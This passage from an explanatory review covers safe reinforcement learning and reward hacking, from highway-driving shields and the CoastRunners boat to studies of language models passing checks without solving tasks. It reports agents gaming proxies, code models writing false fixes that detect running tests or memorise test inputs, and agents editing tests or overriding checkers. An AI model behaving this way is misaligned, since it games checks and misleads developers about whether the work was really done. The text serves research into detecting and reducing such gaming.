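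Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that the ranking depends on the task and the limit. A slightly stricter limit can reduce the agent's return a lot or hardly at all, so researchers who test at a single limit can easily get a misleading result. The fixed multipliers did not do better overall, even though finding them required testing 25 settings per task with ten runs each.

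### Staying safe while learning

The Lagrangian method raises a penalty that is too low in response to observed violations. In the 10-step example, the agent trespassed in every episode until the fifth update. With 100 episodes per update, that would be 500 trespasses. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the method may be unsuitable when safety during training is crucial.

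Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm from 2017, restricts each update so that the new policy should also meet the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls it the first general-purpose algorithm with such a guarantee. But the limit applies to an average, and ten episodes with one accident each have the same average number of accidents as ten episodes where all ten accidents happen in one.

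Blocking actions can prevent violations from the first step of training if the designer knows which actions to block. The shield has to keep the agent within a set of states from which it can always stay safe. Blocking only the last step into danger isn't enough, because a car that is too close to the one in front may no longer be able to stop. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) notes that methods based on an estimate of this safe set often make agents too cautious, with low costs but also low rewards.

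### A reward machine on the highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward machine with blocked actions in a driving simulator. The car can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. A formula gives the safe distance to each nearby vehicle, defined as the gap needed to avoid a crash if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can.

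The reward machine has four states: keeping the lane safely, keeping it unsafely, changing lanes safely and changing lanes unsafely. The reward is the car's speed divided by the desired speed in the two safe states and 0 in the two unsafe ones. The machine's state depends only on the current traffic situation, so the machine stores no history and an ordinary Markovian reward could replace it.

The actual prohibition comes from a table that lists the permitted actions for each of the 16 combinations of safe and unsafe gaps. For example, if only the gap to the car in front is too small, the car may slow down or change lanes. A first DQN chooses among all four actions. If the table doesn't permit its choice, the system turns to another network trained without that action, and so on until one chooses a permitted action. When all four gaps are unsafe, the car must still do something, so the table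 permits only keeping the same speed, which is not necessarily safe.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on two lanes in normal traffic and in traffic where other cars sometimes forced their way into the lane. The table gives the share of test episodes without a collision.

| Method | Normal traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN with a collision penalty | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| DQN with the Lagrangian method | 96.9% | 37.9% |
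| Earlier method that blocks unsafe actions | 100% | 38.0% |
| Full system | 100% | 92.9% |

Removing parts of the system suggests that the reward machine contributed less to safety than two other components. With forced lane changes, the collision-free share fell from 92.9% to 87.1% without the reward machine, to 38.8% without the layered networks that choose a permitted action, and to 37.7% without the rules that adapt the safety checks and actions to more complex traffic, such as cars between lanes. The earlier blocking method also did much better with these rules (87.5%), so a shield's success depends heavily on how well its rules describe the situation.

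On roads with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in normal traffic, but it crashed in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes. The safe distance protects against a car that brakes but not one that suddenly cuts in. For two lanes with forced lane changes, the paper reports no collisions during training, which is hard to reconcile with collisions in 7.1% of episodes afterwards.

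The tests were also easier than real highway driving. The car's top speed was 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the program read the exact positions and speeds of the other vehicles from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them with sensors, and an error of a few metres could make the table permit the wrong action.

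## How agents exploit written rewards, and what reduces it

The bicycle agent that rode in circles and the gridworld agent that kept dropping its key both scored highly on the written reward by doing things their designers didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined it and asked when a reward is safe to optimise.

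### Why safe proxies are rare

The definition compares the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy, which the agent receives. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. An agent that moves from π to π′ then improves according to the proxy while getting worse at the real task. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still treat two policies as equal when the true reward prefers one of them.

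Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The robot receives separate rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, the proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

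The safe cases depend on the robot making a fixed choice of rooms. If it can also act at random, the first pair of rewards becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing earns 0.1 from both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse robot a higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

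The proof is short for agents that can pick one of two policies at random at the start and then follow it. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two with different probabilities produces every level of return in between. Suppose some other policy has the same true return as a mix with a 40% chance of the best policy, and the same proxy return as a mix with a 60% chance. The mix with a 50% chance then has a higher true return than this policy but a lower proxy return. In an unhackable pair the two percentages must therefore always be equal, so the ranking of all policies is the same under both rewards. A longer argument gives the same result for policies that make a new random choice in each state.

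Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, but the designer still has to find it.

A potential-based shaping reward passes the test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the shaped reward is as safe as the original task reward.

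Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach the policies in question. Hackability therefore means that failure is possible, but not necessarily likely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations some base policy encounters. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict, and proves that under certain conditions its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense.

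### Which part of the reward is wrong

A designer can't tell from these definitions whether the mistake is in the guidance, the stated task, the event detector or the relative weights of several objectives.

The best-known failure of guidance comes from the video game CoastRunners, a boat race in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game score. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. One could also say that OpenAI stated the wrong task, since the score was the whole reward. If finishing the race is the task reward,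 a potential that rises along the course would guide the agent without giving it a net reward for circling.

The standard example of a wrongly stated task is a thought experiment that *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) takes from an earlier paper. An office robot is rewarded for cleaning up messes, so it learns to make messes and clean them up. Suppose each piece of rubbish it picks up earns 1, and γ = 0.9. Picking up three pieces in a row is worth 2.71, while picking up and dropping the same piece forever is worth 5.26. The detector works and every pickup is real, but the robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning when the owner wants a clean office.

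Li and colleagues propose stating such goals in temporal logic and using the formula's robustness value as the reward. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this led to better policies than hand-written rewards. However, they scored policies by their robustness, which only their own agents had received as a reward.

Skalse and colleagues cite a robot arm that exploited a faulty detector. It was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the camera and the object, which fooled the learned model that computed its reward. Training favours the behaviour that causes this kind of error, so even a rare error can become routine. Random sensor noise, by contrast, affects an agent whatever it does.

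A designer can list all the right objectives and still give them the wrong weights. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained self-driving cars in simulated traffic, where the true reward combined short journeys with smooth driving. When the proxy reward penalized lane changes too little, larger agents earned a lower true reward. Penalizing acceleration too little did not have this effect, which would have been hard to predict from the formula.

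### Stronger agents and sudden changes

The lane-change proxy was one of nine that Pan and colleagues tested in four simulated environments: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents with networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of these, true reward fell abruptly at some network size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

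In one of these, the agent controlled some of the cars that were joining a highway. The aim was to minimise average journey time, but the proxy reward was based on average speed. Small agents learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and merging slows them all to 27 metres per second. If the car on the ramp stops and never arrives, the others can drive at 30, which raises the average speed to 28.6.

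Training time and fineness of control also mattered, along with network size. In Riverraid, the proxy reward penalized jerky movement too little. The agent at first improved on both rewards, but its true reward declined with longer training. In the traffic task, allowing finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the trained agents, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50%.

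Whether one of the five failures counts as a failure depends on whose preferences are used. In the insulin task, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they scored worse on the true reward, which was the cost of treatment. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger agent.

### Experts who tune a reward to one algorithm

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards on purpose, whereas *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the mistakes people make unintentionally. The test task was a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

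Booth and colleagues first trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 such functions. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the functions was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. A comparison of four algorithms on 107 functions gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

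With only ten agents per function, some of this reshuffling is probably noise. But the largest differences were real. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 more agents, one function led to about 13,000 steps without hunger over all of training with γ = 0.99, and about 94,000 with γ = 0.8.

They then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from a simple reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added shaping. For 53% of participants, the optimal policy under their final reward function was wrong in at least some layouts, typically those where the food and water were far apart.

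One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave that state a reward of 0.3 per step. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) chose rewards this way, by rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Booth and colleagues also found overfitting, which here means tuning a reward to one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is broad because the participant might never have used that algorithm. The study also covers only one gridworld.

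Both studies predate current systems. The closest later evidence on reward designers is about language models, which also write rewards that favour long episodes over finished tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that its generated reward functions are not potential-based, so they may change which policy is best. Researchers have given more attention to Pan's question about stronger agents, mostly by studying language models that write code.

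### Language models and programmatic checks

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a problem, and a program compares the final answer with a stored one or runs unit tests on the model's code. A response that passes typically gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately weak answer check to study what can go wrong. The model must use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer of 1s and 2s. The check requires this format but tests only whether the last pair is correct. A random guess in that format passes one time in four but is fully correct only one time in 4,096. Training compares several responses to the same prompt, so once all of them pass, the reward provides no signal for improving the other ten digits.

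Gaps in real test suites are harder to see. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs in which a fix counts if the project's tests pass. Rajan asked language models to write fixes that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each one against the correct fix to confirm that the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such false fixes for 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One false fix changed its behaviour when it detected that the test functions were running.

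Those models had instructions to cheat, but Rajan also checked recorded attempts that had passed the tests and that developers had used to train a coding model. He ran 873 attempts whose code differed from the correct fix. In 19.4% of them, the program gave a different result than the correct fix on a case that the bug report describes. Many of these differences were harmless, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One wrong fix detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table.

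It is unclear how much damage such gaps do in training. According to Rajan, the preregistered experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which used simple Python problems, found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tests.

Other exploits work even when the tests are strong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests examine the finished code and not how the agent produced it, so an agent can pass by changing the tests or finding the original fix in the project's history. Removing such information from the environment reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts.

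Models that learn to exploit a weak check can also carry the habit to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers in a number puzzle. On separate programming problems, they then wrote code that only reproduced the expected test results. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. This doesn't happen with every model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry the habit from one problem to another.

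### Do stronger models exploit checks more?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test might require all three in one query.

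Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Giving agents more time to search for solutions did not reliably close the gap.

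An agent that honestly tries to combine the features and fails also does worse on the hidden tests, so not all of the gap is hacking in the usual sense. This may partly explain why stronger models had smaller gaps, a result that seems to contradict Pan and colleagues.

Other studies disagree on whether larger models hack rewards less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models and a better reward each reduced hacking, but the largest model with the better reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *Countdown-Code* found that larger models and those specialised in coding were more vulnerable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of flaw did not predict whether it would exploit another.

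A stronger model is better at both exploiting a check and passing it honestly. In Pan's merging task, no honest policy could match the speed gained by blocking the ramp, so greater ability led the agent away from the goal. With a good test suite, a correct program can pass every test, so greater ability can help the model do the task as intended. The effect of greater ability probably depends a lot on whether an honest solution can score as well as an exploit, and on how hard the honest solution is.

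*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted older safety gridworlds for language models and concluded that the failures come from optimising a proxy with a capable model. If so, better exploration won't remove them.

### Shaping rewards for language models

Some researchers use "reward shaping" for any change to a reward that makes training go better. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, work with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between responses. A language model can learn to produce text that gets extremely high scores but that nobody would like. Their method takes the score r of a response, subtracts the score of a reference response and applies a sigmoid:

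reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, and one that scores 10 points higher gets barely more. The model therefore gains little from pushing the score to extremes.

Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, a judge model preferred the trained model's responses in 70.8% of comparisons with the sigmoid and 0.1% with the raw score, after adjusting for length. But the best version saved during training was only slightly better with the sigmoid. The sigmoid mainly keeps a good model good for longer, which makes it easier to choose when to stop. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic that extreme rewards could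 destabilise.

This approach can't fix a unit test that passes wrong programs. The test returns only two values, pass or fail, and a sigmoid maps them to two other values, so a wrong program that passes still gets the same reward as a correct one. Fu and colleagues tested it only on dialogue and leave reasoning tasks to future work.

A few groups have tried potential-based shaping with language models. The progress scores in *World Potential Model*, described earlier, raised success rates but lost part of the guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on the predicted response length and recommends keeping the predictor fixed during training. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the model's reasoning as the potential.

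GRPO usually compares the total rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, shaping adds the same amount to each total, so it has no effect on training. The reasoning paper keeps the final potential, which leaves a bonus for the quality of the finished response. The rule that terminal states have zero potential would remove that bonus, so the telescoping sum alone isn't enough to prove the paper's theorem that shaping doesn't change the best policy.

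Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it can't stop a model from exploiting a weak check, because it preserves the original reward's best policies, including those that cheat.

Reward machines seem to be untested for training language models. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had language models write reward machines, but used the machines to train other agents. A reward machine could in principle withhold reward for the shortcuts described in *The Verification Horizon*. For example, it could move to a failure state when the agent edits a test file, and give no reward even if all the tests then pass. It would still need a reliable detector for each forbidden shortcut.

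### Matching the remedy to the mistake

If the flaw is in the guidance rewards, deriving them from a potential function prevents them from changing which policies are optimal, provided that the designer also handles terminal states correctly. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and still use the first to measure the results.

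If the task is wrong, the designer needs evidence from outside the reward. *SpecBench* shows that hidden tests can provide it, but only while nobody optimises against them. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the agent Codex had its largest gap under the search method that always kept the program with the best visible score. If a designer kept choosing programs by their hidden score, the hidden tests would gradually come to work like visible ones. Watching the agent also helps, as with the humanoid that threw its package.

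Using several detectors can help when one is easy to fool. A second camera at the side would probably have exposed the robot arm. If two detectors each wrongly report success 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. But training undermines that independence, because it favours any behaviour that fools both. In tests by Fu and colleagues, averaging the weights of five learned reward models raised the preference rate from 0.1% to 60.7%, still below the 70.8% for the sigmoid.

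Wrong weights are the hardest mistakes to find by reading the reward, since every term looks reasonable. If an objective is really a limit, a constrained method removes the need to choose a weight for it. For other objectives, the designer has to train agents and look at what they do. Because of the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found, a test with a small agent may not predict what a larger one will do.

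Inspection works best for mistakes in the logic. Software can find a profitable loop in a reward machine, and a person can see that a program rewards the same event twice. Repairs also need checking. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong fixes, but 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix. Another model judged seven tasks to be repaired, but only one was. Running each new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one was much more reliable, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training dataset.

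A readable specification can be checked for errors and still state the wrong task. For example, "Maximise the average speed of all cars" is one line long and can be programmed without bugs, but someone still has to notice that a car standing still on the ramp would raise the average.
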